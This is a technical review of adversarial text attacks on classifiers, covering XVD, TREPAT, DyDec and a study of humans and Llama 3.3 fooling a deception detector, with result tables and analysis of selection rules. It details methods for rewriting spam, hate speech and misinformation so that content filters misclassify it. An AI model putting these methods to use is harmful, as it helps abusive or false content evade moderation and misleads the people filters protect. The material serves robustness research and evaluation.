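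Iyyer and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the paraphrases works, so they don't need a selection rule. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) points out that neither their paper nor their code explains how to choose among the ten templates, and selects the paraphrase that scores highest on confusing the victim and on mutual implication with the original. Roth and colleagues ran the version of SCPN in OpenAttack, a library of text attacks. That version tries ten fixed templates and returns the first paraphrase that flips the label. It doesn't filter for similarity, which explains results such as "I'm sorry but that's the atomic weight of silver", returned for the question above. XVD's margin over SCPN therefore reflects its selection rule as well as its training.

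### Results on six datasets

The tests cover tweets labelled for hate speech, TREC questions, sentences labelled as subjective or objective (SUBJ), Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Financial PhraseBank and short texts labelled with one of six emotions. No text has more than 32 tokens. The attacked classifiers are a small ELECTRA model (a variant of BERT) and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT).

Roth and colleagues rank the attacks by validated success rate, the share of inputs for which the returned text flips the label and also meets three conditions:

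- a BERTScore similarity of at least 0.85;
- a fluency score of at least −4, based on how probable the text is under the language model BART (values closer to 0 are better);
- a probability of at least 0.6 that the text does not contradict the original.

The table gives this rate in per cent, first for ELECTRA and then for DistilBERT. XVD's figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations.

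| Texts | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | SCPN | XVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 37, 38 | 29, 30 | 12, 13 | 46 ± 2, 59 ± 8 |
| TREC | 33, 32 | 18, 19 | 25, 27 | 58 ± 2, 37 ± 8 |
| SUBJ | 46, 40 | 24, 24 | 28, 23 | 63 ± 3, 14 ± 12 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 47, 46 | 34, 36 | 28, 27 | 30 ± 5, 28 ± 10 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 32, 43 | 33, 41 | 14, 19 | 72 ± 15, 25 ± 15 |
| Emotion | 66, 67 | 53, 54 | 37, 41 | 64 ± 14, 87 ± 0 |

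XVD beat BERT-Attack on four datasets with ELECTRA and three with DistilBERT. The win on TREC with DistilBERT and the loss on Emotion with ELECTRA were both smaller than the standard deviation. On Rotten Tomatoes, XVD barely beat SCPN, which is not trained against the victim.

The variation between seeds matters because an attacker may train only one model. With standard deviations of 15 percentage points on Financial PhraseBank, one training run could easily be twice as successful as another. Some of the reported deviations are unreliable. For ELECTRA, all five on TREC are identical to those on hate speech. One of them is 4 points, for a flip rate that averages 99 per cent. Three rates with that average cannot vary so much without exceeding 100 per cent, so the row looks like a copying error.

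XVD wins mainly because it changes the label more often, for 80 to 100 per cent of the inputs compared with 50 to 90 per cent for BERT-Attack. Hate-speech tweets contain a lot of slang, and Roth and colleagues suspect that it has few synonyms the word-substitution attacks can use. XVD's text was of lower quality. BERT-Attack had the higher BERTScore similarity in all 12 comparisons (0.96 versus 0.89 on hate speech) and the higher fluency score too. This is partly expected, because a text that keeps most of its words will score well on both.

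On the contradiction check, BERT-Attack had the better average in seven of the 12 comparisons and XVD in four, with one tie. Roth and colleagues also cite this check when they describe XVD as very strong at retaining the original label. The check may even favour XVD, because the list of models in the earlier version suggests that the entailment model used in training and selection was also used to score the results.

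The training can go badly wrong, as it did on SUBJ with DistilBERT as the victim. XVD flipped 98 per cent of the labels, but only 14 per cent of the inputs gave a validated success. The average similarity (0.82) and average fluency (−4.04) were both below the thresholds. With ELECTRA as the victim, the validated success rate on SUBJ was 63 per cent.

Roth and colleagues also attacked a T5 classifier, which needs no vocabulary mapping, to see whether the mapping weakens the attack. On Financial PhraseBank, they report a validated success rate of 44 per cent for T5, compared with 39 for ELECTRA and 28 for DistilBERT, and suggest that the mapping may reduce the success rate. However, their main table lists 72 per cent for ELECTRA. If that is right, XVD did much better against ELECTRA with the mapping than against T5 without it. XVD beats BERT-Attack on ELECTRA with either figure, so its total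 of seven wins does not change.

XVD generated and chose a text in less than a second on every dataset. BERT-Attack averaged 0.36 seconds on TREC but 25.2 seconds on hate speech. If XVD needs the full 12 hours of training, an attacker would have to process about 1,800 hate-speech tweets before XVD saved any time. On TREC, XVD would save little or no time.

### The GAN baseline's score of zero

The GAN attack had a validated success rate of 0.00 in all 12 tests. It flipped between 35 and 84 per cent of the labels, but its average similarity was never above 0.84 and its fluency was around −6, so the texts were largely unrelated to the originals.

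These results may be weak evidence about the search that Zhao and colleagues designed. The GAN attack in OpenAttack has two modes. The default, trained on film reviews, passes the input through an autoencoder once and returns the result if it flips the label. It never searches for a nearby vector, and the code has a comment that something may be wrong at this step. The other mode searches, but tries ten vectors per radius instead of 100, stops after six rounds and handles only about ten words. Roth and colleagues do not state which mode they used, and their published code, puzzler10's *xvd*, includes a slightly modified copy of the library. In either mode, a generator trained on film reviews or image captions would handle financial news and slang poorly.

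### The same method in five languages

*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to product reviews and tweets in English, German, French and Spanish, and to tweets in Arabic. It replaces the entailment term with a language detector, because the paraphraser otherwise mixes languages, as in "Solch ein ayuda!" for a German review. The attack again returns the successful candidate with the highest quality score, which now combines similarity, language and drift.

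XVD uses 32 queries per text. With so few queries, it clearly outperformed multilingual versions of BAE-R and CLARE. In many cases, at least one of them overtook it, but only with 512 queries or more.

Without an entailment term, the quality score does not directly check whether a rewrite contradicts the original. A French customer calls a new battery disappointing and hardly better ("à peine mieux") than the old one. In the rewrite, the battery is much better ("bien mieux") and the disappointment is gone. The classifier switches from negative to positive, which is the correct label for the new text, but the rewrite still meets all the conditions for a validated success.

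## TREPAT and other attacks that prompt a large language model

XVD and the reinforcement-learning paraphraser have to train against a victim classifier before attacking it. An attacker who uses a general-purpose language model needs only a prompt, because the model can already rephrase text. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) presented an early attack of this kind, PromptAttack, which prompts a model to write texts that fool that same model. The prompts contain specific instructions, such as to replace at most two words, add typing errors or paraphrase the sentence.

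In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) argue that PromptAttack does not suit content filters, because outsiders have no access to the filter's model and that model may not be able to generate text. Their attack, TREPAT, takes rephrasings from a separate language model, breaks them into small edits and searches for a combination that changes the victim's label.

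### From rephrasings to separate edits

TREPAT works as follows:

1. It splits the text into fragments at line breaks and between sentences. It also splits at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks if the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters.
2. It asks a language model for five rephrasings of each fragment.
3. It aligns each rephrasing with the original by Wagner and Fischer's method and merges neighbouring operations into one edit.
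4. It discards edits that only insert or only delete words, and edits that change more than two-thirds of the fragment or one-third of the whole text.
5. It combines the remaining edits by beam search with a width of 5 and stops as soon as the label flips.
6. If it runs out of edits, it asks the language model to rephrase the best text so far and continues from there.

The splitting is necessary because small language models tend to leave out parts of long sentences. But if the fragments are very short, the model has too little context to rephrase them accurately.

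Step 3 sets TREPAT apart from the paraphrasers in the previous sections. TREPAT prompts the model to change as little as possible, but the rephrasings still contain many changes, while a good adversarial example may need only one changed word.

The filter in step 4 removes pure insertions and deletions because they often come from text that the model has moved. Applying only half of such a move would repeat or lose the moved words. The filter doesn't catch every case. Suppose a review contains "this film is a quiet delight" and the model writes "this quiet film is a joy". The alignment gives an insertion of "quiet", which TREPAT discards, and a replacement of "quiet delight" with "joy", which it can keep. Applying only the replacement gives "this film is a joy", which loses the word "quiet".

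Przybyła and colleagues compared six language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters and found that larger models brought little benefit. The smallest, a Llama model, scored best on the two tasks with the longest texts. The researchers chose OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters, for its openness, although it did not score best on any of the four tasks.

They also tried six prompts, none of which mentions a classifier. The prompt asking for an informal style scored highest for propaganda, fact-checking and news articles, and the one asking for a formal style scored highest for rumours on Twitter. A prompt that told the model to make changes and only "try to" preserve the meaning did about as well as a plain request to rephrase.

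### Seven versions of a sentence about food prices

One of the models rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". Aligning the two sentences gives three edits:

- A: "rise of" becomes "surge in";
- B: "is resulting in" becomes "has caused";
- C: "discontent" becomes "unease".

BERT-Attack could not make edit B, because it replaces one word at a time. TREPAT can apply or leave out each of the three edits, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 altered versions.

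| Edits | Sentence | Word edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | The recent surge in food prices is resulting in widespread discontent. | 2 |
| B | The recent rise of food prices has caused widespread discontent. | 3 |
| C | The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread unease. | 1 |
| A, B | The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread discontent. | 5 |
| A, C | The recent surge in food prices is resulting in widespread unease. | 3 |
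| B, C | The recent rise of food prices has caused widespread unease. | 4 |
| A, B, C | The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease. | 6 |

TREPAT first tests the versions with one edit. If none of them flips the label, it ranks them by how far they lower the victim's probability for the original label, then adds a second edit to each. The beam holds five versions and no stage has more than three, so the search can reach all seven with at most seven queries. TREPAT tests the full rephrasing last. That version changes more than half of the sentence, although each edit alone passes the filter.

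TREPAT favours small changes by starting from one edit, but it counts edits rather than words and returns the first version that flips the label. Suppose B and C would both do so. If TREPAT tests B first, it returns B, which has a word edit distance of 3, and never tests C, which has a distance of 1.

The search also cannot apply only part of an edit. "The recent surge of food prices" would be a one-word change, but edit A replaces "of" as well, and TREPAT has no rollback to restore it. The search cannot find a smaller change that the language model never proposed.

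As in BeamAttack, the beam search may also discard edits that a successful attack requires. If there are seven edits and only the two weakest flip the label when combined, the first stage discards both, so the search never tests the pair.

### Results with a limit of 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on the four tasks of BODEGA, a benchmark that two of them helped design. They estimated that social media sites let a user submit 10 to 100 posts a day, and they limited each attack to 50 queries per text. TREPAT still has an advantage over an ordinary user because it sees the victim model's scores.

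The baselines include BeamAttack with narrow search settings, BERT-Attack, and a version of BERT-Attack that attacks words in random order. Ordinary BERT-Attack first ranks the words, which takes about one query per word, so on a long text it can reach the query limit before it replaces any.

The table gives results against a BERT classifier. "TREPAT-full" is the attack described above, and "TREPAT-simple" uses the model's rephrasings whole. Each cell shows the share of texts whose classification changed, followed by the BODEGA score, which also accounts for meaning and spelling.

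| Texts | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | BeamAttack | TREPAT-simple | TREPAT-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35%, 0.23 | 35%, 0.23 | 24%, 0.17 | 56%, 0.16 | 39%, 0.23 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.12 | 10%, 0.09 | 64%, 0.38 | 44%, 0.33 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5%, 0.03 | 6%, 0.03 | 4%, 0.03 | 17%, 0.10 | 14%, 0.12 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0%, 0.00 | 11%, 0.07 | 0%, 0.00 | 30%, 0.26 | 19%, 0.17 |

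TREPAT-full and BERT-Attack have the same BODEGA score on short propaganda sentences, but TREPAT leads on longer texts. BERT-Attack and BeamAttack never changed the classifier's decision on a news article, and both used all 50 queries every time. BERT-Attack succeeds on some of these articles when it ranks the words at random, so part of TREPAT's lead over standard BERT-Attack comes from not having to rank words.

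TREPAT can explore only a small part of a long article. A rephrasing typically contains about five edits, so one fragment can yield up to 25 edits. An article with 35 fragments may have several hundred, too many to test each one even once with 50 queries. On news articles, TREPAT-full probably succeeds mostly when a single edit is enough.

Przybyła and colleagues also attacked a recurrent network and two classifiers built on Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier, counting the tie on propaganda, one of the two versions of TREPAT had the highest BODEGA score. BERT-Attack scored highest in the other, against the larger Gemma classifier on propaganda. In their text, the researchers describe BERT-Attack's results on propaganda more favorably than their tables support, since TREPAT-full scored highest against both the recurrent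 network and the smaller Gemma classifier.

Whether the Gemma classifiers were harder to fool than BERT depended on the attack. On news articles, TREPAT-simple succeeded less often against the Gemma classifiers (about 23 per cent, compared with 30 for BERT). BERT-Attack with random ordering succeeded more often against them, with 28 per cent against the smaller Gemma classifier and 20 against the larger one, compared with 11 for BERT.

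Averaged over all 16 combinations, the BODEGA scores at 50 queries are 0.24 for TREPAT-simple, 0.23 for TREPAT-full, 0.15 for BERT-Attack with random ordering, 0.14 for ordinary BERT-Attack and 0.08 for BeamAttack. Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries. Both versions of TREPAT stayed clearly ahead at 10 and 100, but BeamAttack led at 250. TREPAT is a good choice for an attacker with few queries, but one with several hundred may do better by searching through single words.

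### Whole rephrasings or separate edits

TREPAT-simple fools classifiers more often than TREPAT-full in every test because it makes larger changes. The next table shows how similar the successful examples against BERT are to the original texts, with character similarity and semantic similarity in each cell. For news, the BERT-Attack column uses the version with random ordering because the standard version had no successes.

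| Texts | BERT-Attack | TREPAT-simple | TREPAT-full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.92, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.82, 0.71 |
| Fact-checking | 0.97, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.82 |
| Rumours | 0.97, 0.53 | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.94, 0.87 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.99, 0.67 | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.94 |

The drawback is greatest on propaganda. TREPAT-simple changed BERT's decision for 56 per cent of the sentences, compared with 39 per cent for TREPAT-full, but its character similarity was only 0.46, compared with 0.82, so its BODEGA score was lower (0.16 compared with 0.23). TREPAT-full also had the higher BODEGA score against the other three classifiers.

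On fact-checking and hyperpartisan news, TREPAT-simple had the higher BODEGA score against all four. On rumours, it was ahead only against the recurrent network.

Text length explains much of the result on news. A propaganda example is usually one sentence, so rephrasing a whole fragment can replace most of the text. In a 709-word article, TREPAT-simple's character similarity of 0.98 corresponds to roughly 100 changed characters, about the length of one sentence, compared with about 35 for TREPAT-full. Both changes are small relative to the article, so TREPAT-simple's larger change hardly lowers its BODEGA score, while its higher success rate raises it.

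An attacker who used BODEGA scores to choose between the two versions would pick TREPAT-simple, which applies whole rephrasings, for news. But TREPAT-full changes about a third as many characters when it succeeds, which would matter to an attacker who wants the smallest change. The two versions also succeed on different sets of articles. TREPAT-full fails on many that TREPAT-simple can flip, possibly because no small edit is enough to flip them.

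BERT-Attack changes fewer characters than TREPAT-full on the three tasks with shorter texts, but its semantic similarity is lower on two of them. On rumours, the gap is large (0.53 compared with 0.87). A replacement phrase from a language model can be longer than a single substituted word and still be closer to the original meaning. Human annotators also judged more often that TREPAT had preserved the meaning better.

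The automatic scores probably exaggerate the difference on long texts. On news articles, BERT-Attack with random ordering had a semantic similarity of only 0.67, even though it changed less than 1 per cent of the characters. A few substitutions in a 700-word article are unlikely to lower the average that much. BODEGA pairs up the sentences of long texts before it scores them, and changes in spacing or punctuation might disrupt this pairing.

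The language model also limits TREPAT because it often replaces crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that do not fit the style of the original. Przybyła and colleagues report that their filter removes most of these edits, but this leaves TREPAT with fewer usable edits for the kind of text that content filters are meant to catch.

### DyDec: rewriting with feedback from the victim

TREPAT's search uses the victim's response to decide which edits to combine, but its language model never receives that response. DyDec (Dynamic Deceptor), an attack from *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), puts the response into the prompts and has a language model revise its text until the victim accepts it.

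The victim is also a language model, which classifies texts by following an instruction. DyDec adds four further roles, each with its own prompt:

- the reasoning model explains why the text might have received its label;
- the "red" model turns this explanation into instructions for a rewrite;
- the attacking model follows the instructions;
- the similarity checker compares the result with the original on a scale of 1 to 10.

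If the rewrite fails to flip the label or scores too low on similarity, the reasoning model explains the failure and the red model revises its instructions. DyDec allows up to eight rounds of feedback and returns the first text that meets both conditions. The similarity threshold is 7 with GPT-4o as the checker and 6 with Llama-3-70B.

The attack needs only the victim's labels and submits at most about ten texts to it, compared with TREPAT's limit of 50. However, each round takes several calls to a language model. With GPT-4o in every role, an attack cost 7 US cents per text on average. A simpler version, StaDec (Static Deceptor), leaves out the reasoning and red models and cost 1.5 cents. In StaDec, the only feedback the attacking model gets is whether its last text flipped the label and was similar enough.

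Sultana and colleagues attacked samples of 100 to 300 texts from five collections and kept only those that the victim had classified correctly. In the first two result columns of the table, the same model writes the texts, checks them and is the victim, and each cell gives the success rate for Llama-3-70B, then GPT-4o. In the last column, GPT-4o writes and checks the texts and Llama-3-70B is the victim.

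| Texts | DyDec: Llama, GPT-4o | StaDec: Llama, GPT-4o | DyDec: GPT-4o against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 64%, 52% | 74%, 25% | 53% |
| Other spam | 61%, 47% | 75%, 44% | 48% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 99%, 97% | 90%, 92% | 93% |
| Toxic comments | 86%, 75% | 60%, 75% | 53% |
| False political statements | 100%, 65% | 100%, 63% | 61% |

In the same tests, PromptAttack never succeeded on more than 1.2 per cent of the texts, even though Sultana and colleagues removed its limits on how much it could change a text. They are rivals measuring a competing attack, but the result fits their argument that general instructions to add typing errors or swap synonyms no longer fool large models.

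The success rates depend heavily on the model that checks similarity. Against Llama, DyDec succeeded on every false political statement when Llama also wrote and checked the texts, but on only 61 per cent when GPT-4o did both. When GPT-4o attacked Llama, the success rates on four of the five collections were within five percentage points of those when it attacked itself. Sultana and colleagues attribute this to the attacking model's ability to write. GPT-4o also judged similarity more strictly. The researchers found that Llama gave high similarity scores to many StaDec texts that contained only fragments of the original, which helps explain StaDec's high success rates on spam.

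The results also vary between runs. At the same similarity threshold, GPT-4o's success rate on toxic comments is 75 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 69 per cent in another.

### A small change that alters the label and a large one that keeps it

Sultana and colleagues report similarity scores but not edit distances. For GPT-4o, the average cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 across collections. For Llama, it fell to 0.10 on hateful tweets, while the similarity checker gave the same texts an average of 7.7 out of 10.

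They argue that cosine similarity is the less reliable of the two. As evidence, they compare a sentence that calls a project "a complete success" with one that calls it "a complete failure". The pair has a cosine similarity of 0.82 and a BERTScore of 0.96, but GPT-4o gives it 1 out of 10. This shows that GPT-4o can recognise an obvious contradiction, but not that the checker notices when a rewrite has lost the property that determines its label.

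DyDec's instructions encourage that kind of loss. In one example, a tweet rates a woman as "a 6" and calls her by a sexist insult. The reasoning model flags the insult as derogatory, and the red model then generates an instruction to rewrite the tweet without any hateful or offensive language. The attacking model replaces the insult with "person", drops "literally" and shortens "hahaha". These three edits flip the label. But without the insult, "not offensive" is a defensible label, so the attack may not have fooled the classifier.

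An example with a political statement has the same problem. The rewrite changes the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company into the claim that he "supported" it, which also takes three word edits. The second claim is weaker, and a fact-checker would have to examine it separately.

A spam message shows the reverse. The original asks the recipient to call a number about "an important customer service announcement". The rewrite mentions changes to a billing process and a monthly subscription, and politely asks the recipient to call and confirm some details. Only the word "have" and the phone number appear in the same order in both messages. The word edit distance is 38, although the original has only 15 words, and the cosine similarity is 0.29. The rewrite still tries to get someone to call the same number, so its correct label is still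 spam. A smallest-change rule would rank the other two rewrites far above this one.

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewrites of hateful and toxic texts are less aggressive than the originals. They also found that the attacking model replaced links and phone numbers in spam with placeholders and sometimes added fictional scenarios to false news.

This affects how to interpret the transfer test, in which Sultana and colleagues submitted DyDec's successful texts to other classifiers. A classifier that had played no part in the attack also labelled all the rewritten tweets inoffensive. They present this as evidence that the attack transfers well, but if the rewrites had removed the offensive content, any good classifier would also label them inoffensive.

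### Human attackers and Llama 3.3 against a deception classifier

For some tasks, rewording a text does not by itself change the correct label. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that predicts whether a personal story is true or invented. A story about a real breakfast remains true however someone phrases it, as long as the facts stay the same.

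The target classifier was ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model that classified 78 per cent of the test stories correctly. The attackers were people recruited online and Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each had to make a true story look invented or an invented one look true while keeping its meaning and staying within 20 words of its length. After every attempt, they received the classifier's label and confidence for the original and all their versions. The attack ended when the label flipped or after ten attempts.

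The classifier had labelled all the chosen stories correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. After exclusions, 223 attacks by people and 278 by Llama remained. The table gives the success rates and the average number of attempts before an attacker reached its largest effect, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

| Direction | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented story to "true" | 52.7%, 4.2 attempts | 90.6%, 2.4 attempts |
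| True story to "invented" | 52.2%, 4.7 attempts | 4.2%, 3.9 attempts |

Across both directions, people succeeded in 52 per cent of their attacks and Llama in 54 per cent. But Llama, unlike people, succeeded almost only in making invented stories look true, which is also the more useful direction for someone spreading false stories.

Feedback did not help Llama make true stories look invented. It received the classifier's label after each failed attempt but kept making the same kinds of changes. Its versions used longer words, more complex sentences and fewer expressions about thinking, whichever label was the target. People used fewer expressions about thinking to make a story look true and more to make it look invented. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training a model to be honest and helpful may leave it without a good representation of how liars write, but they did not test this.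 The weakness may also be partly specific to Llama. Qwen 3, one of the two other models they tried, had nearly twice Llama's average effect on true stories, though it was less effective overall.

In a second experiment, Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase the same stories once, without mentioning deception or a classifier. Paraphrasing alone made the classifier accept 35.4 per cent of the invented stories as true. When the prompt described the attack, the first attempt succeeded in 53.8 per cent of cases, and up to ten attempts with feedback raised this to 90.6 per cent. The study did not include ten attempts without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the last increase comes from feedback rather than from having more attempts.

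The exclusions favour both Llama and the human attackers. Llama produced at least one text that was too short in 52 of its 330 attacks, and Pfründer and colleagues removed these attacks instead of counting them as failures. They also removed the 70 human-written versions that preserved the story least well, as measured by other participants' ratings of how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the story. Llama's versions were rated as highly as the originals, so none were removed for this reason.

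A short summary cannot show whether smaller details have changed. In one story, the narrator picks up a niece "around 9am" and takes her to breakfast. Llama's version leaves out the time and adds that the day was perfect for creating "lasting memories". The human version keeps the time, and it flipped the label on the first attempt. Llama's version left the classifier at 50.4 per cent confidence that the story was invented.

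Pfründer and colleagues measured the size of the changes by 30 linguistic features rather than by edit distance. Llama and the human attackers differed on 22 of these, and Llama generally made the larger changes. On average, Llama's versions had only one or two more words than the originals but 34 more syllables. Their estimated reading level rose by about eight school grades, compared with three for the human versions. A simple statistical model using these features distinguished Llama's versions from the originals without error in a test with 114 texts. For human versions, the same type of model was right 70 per cent of the time.

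## How the number of candidates and the selection rule affect the result

An attacker who generates whole rewrites has to decide how many to generate and which of the successful ones to use. XVD generates 32 candidates per text, the reinforcement-learning paraphraser 48, and RewritingSampler 100. Some attacks return the smallest successful change, while others return the most similar text or the first one that works.

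### The chance of at least one success

Suppose every candidate succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happens to the others. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each candidate independently has a 4 per cent chance of success (p = 0.04), the chance that at least one succeeds is 4 per cent with one candidate, 34 per cent with 10, 86 per cent with 48 and 98 per cent with 100.

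The formula overestimates the success rates reported by Roth and colleagues. Before they trained their paraphraser to attack, an average of 1.9 of its 48 candidates per TREC question succeeded against BERT. That makes p about 0.04, so the attack should succeed on about 86 per cent of the questions, but it succeeded on only 42.2 per cent. Against DistilBERT, the average was 2.3 successes, which predicts a rate of 91 per cent, but the actual rate was 47.4 per cent. If the averages cover only questions with at least one success, the prediction for BERT falls to 55 per cent, which is still too high.

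### Unequal inputs and near-identical candidates

The shortfall arises partly because some questions are much easier to attack than others. Suppose p is 0.08 for half of the questions and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.04, but at least one of the 48 candidates succeeds on only 49 per cent of the questions. Further successes on the same easy question do not raise that percentage.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula with an average p gives an upper limit on the success rate. The failure probability (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p, so its average over inputs with different p is higher than its value at the average p. They study language models that answer the same problem many times, but the same mathematics applies to generating many adversarial candidates. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the same point about repeated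 security tests and notes that it holds even when the attempts on each task are independent.

The average is also of little use for predicting how much additional candidates would help. Suppose p is 0.093 for 42.6 per cent of the questions and 0 for the rest. These values reproduce both BERT figures, and doubling the candidates to 96 would raise the success rate only from 42.2 to 42.6 per cent. A beta distribution, a common model for rates between 0 and 1, can fit the same two figures with many questions that are very hard but not impossible. In that case, 96 candidates would succeed on about 50 per cent of the questions, and reaching 71 per cent would take about 950.

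Under the beta distribution, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to n^(−α), where α depends on how many inputs have a p close to 0. For the TREC figures, α would be about 0.24, so each doubling of n would remove only about 15 per cent of the remaining failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the distribution of p near 0 determines whether average success follows such a curve. An attacker therefore needs success rates for several values of n to judge whether more candidates are worthwhile.

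The candidates may also resemble one another. The TREC experiment used beam search, which produces near-copies, so its 48 candidates were not independent. If all the questions were equally difficult, the 42.2 per cent would mean that the 48 candidates were equivalent to only about 14 independent ones. On Rotten Tomatoes, the untrained paraphraser wrote 48 candidates with each method, but its success rate with beam search was only about half its rate with random sampling.

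Near-copies have a different effect under random sampling. The draws for one input are independent even if many of them give the same sentence, so the formula holds for that input with its own p. But if the model nearly always writes the same sentence for an input, p is close to 1 when that sentence fools the victim and close to 0 when it doesn't, so repetition makes p vary more between inputs.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, measured how success grows with the number of candidates. They attacked FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, with paraphrases of 185 sentences from Financial PhraseBank. After filtering, each sentence had a median of 35 paraphrases, from which they drew smaller sets at random. Sets of 4 contained a successful paraphrase for about 11 per cent of the sentences, sets of 25 for 31 per cent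 and the full sets for 39 per cent. If every paraphrase had the same probability p of success, the result for sets of 4 would predict 52 per cent for sets of 25. Because the draws were random, the order in which the attack wrote the paraphrases cannot explain the shortfall, so it must come from differences between sentences.

### The smallest change among several successes

More candidates also give the attacker more successes to choose from. Let F(d) be the probability that a successful candidate has a word edit distance of at most d. The smallest distance among m independent successes is greater than d only if all m distances are, so

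P(smallest distance ≤ d) = 1 − (1 − F(d))ᵐ.

Suppose 10 per cent of the successes change one word, 15 per cent change two, 25 per cent change three, 25 per cent change four and 25 per cent change five.

| Successes to choose from | Chance that the smallest is one edit | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |

The probability that a candidate succeeds with at most d edits is p · F(d), where p is the probability that a candidate succeeds at all and F(d) is the fraction of successes that use at most d edits. If p is 0.04 and F(1) is 0.10, then 48 candidates have an 86 per cent chance of including a success but only a 17.5 per cent chance of including a one-word success. Raising the chance of a one-word success to 85 per cent takes 480 candidates. Finding a success with at most d edits takes about 1/F(d) times as many candidates as finding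 any success with the same probability.

If the generator never produces a successful text with only one word changed, F(1) is 0 and generating more candidates won't yield one. DILMA seems to have come close to this on AG's News, where its successful texts differed from the originals in most of their words. The distances also vary between inputs. Inputs with few successes probably need large changes, so selection is likely to matter most where there are the fewest successes to choose from.

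### XVD with different numbers of candidates

Roth and colleagues varied the number of candidates that XVD generates for each sentence from Financial PhraseBank, using three random seeds per setting. As expected, the share of flipped labels rose with the number of candidates. Similarity and fluency peaked at about four candidates and then declined, while the entailment measure stayed roughly constant from eight onwards. The validated success rate, which also requires adequate text quality, levelled off at 32 candidates.

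The early improvement occurs because XVD has nothing to select from with one candidate, but with four it can reject a poor text if a better one also flips the label. The later decline is more surprising, because an attacker with more candidates should be able to choose a better text.

Much of the decline may occur because Roth and colleagues average text quality only over inputs whose label flipped, and a larger n adds harder inputs to this group. Suppose four candidates flip 70 of 100 inputs, with an average similarity of 0.90. With 32 candidates, the same 70 inputs get slightly better rewrites, averaging 0.91, and another 25 flip with rewrites that average 0.82. The overall average falls to 0.89, although no input has a worse result than before.

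XVD's search method makes this explanation plausible. In this test, each group in the diverse beam search held two texts. A group depends only on the groups before it, so the first four candidates should be the same whether n is 4 or 32. A larger n mainly adds texts from later groups, which the diversity penalty pushes towards less probable words. Once a candidate passes all the thresholds, adding more candidates cannot lower the best quality score among those that pass.

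However, XVD selects candidates by embedding similarity, entailment and drift, while the reported similarity and fluency come from BERTScore and BART. A new candidate can score better on XVD's selection measures but worse on the reported ones, so some inputs may have received worse texts. Comparing only the inputs that flip at every value of n would separate this effect from changes in which inputs flip, but Roth and colleagues don't report this comparison.

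The validated success rate avoids this problem because it counts every input, flipped or not. It rises with the number of candidates up to 32, which shows that many of the additional flips passed the quality checks. But the test covers only one dataset, and XVD's results on it varied greatly between seeds.

### Six candidates and four selection rules

The choice of selection rule can matter as much as the number of candidates. For example, six rewrites of the positive review "the film is funnier than the book" might all change the victim model's label to "negative". In the table, the word edits and character similarities are real, but the other scores are invented. XVD's quality score is similarity plus entailment minus drift, and the BODEGA score here is semantic similarity times character similarity.

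| Candidate | Word edits | Sentence similarity | XVD quality score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film is no funnier than the book | **1** | 0.93 | 0.93 + 0.03 − 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.50 |
| the book is funnier than the film | 2 | **0.98** | 0.98 + 0.05 − 0.70 = 0.33 | 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.45 |
| the film is unlike the book | 2 | 0.88 | **0.88 + 0.94 − 0.20 = 1.62** | 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.44 |
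| the film is funier than the bok | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.50 = 0.10 | **0.80 × 0.94 = 0.75** |
| the movie is funnier than the novel | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.40 = 1.50 | 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.67 |
| the film gets more laughs than the book | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 + 0.92 − 0.45 = 1.37 | 0.82 × 0.64 = 0.53 |

Each rule selects a different text. Minimising word edits selects "no funnier", which removes the compliment with one edit. Maximising sentence similarity selects the text that swaps "film" and "book", because it contains exactly the same words as the original. XVD's rule rejects both because their entailment scores are below its threshold, but it selects "the film is unlike the book". The original implies this sentence, and XVD doesn't check whether the sentence implies the original, so a rewrite can leave out the praise and still score well. Maximising the BODEGA score selects the text with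 two spelling mistakes, which keep the meaning but look careless.

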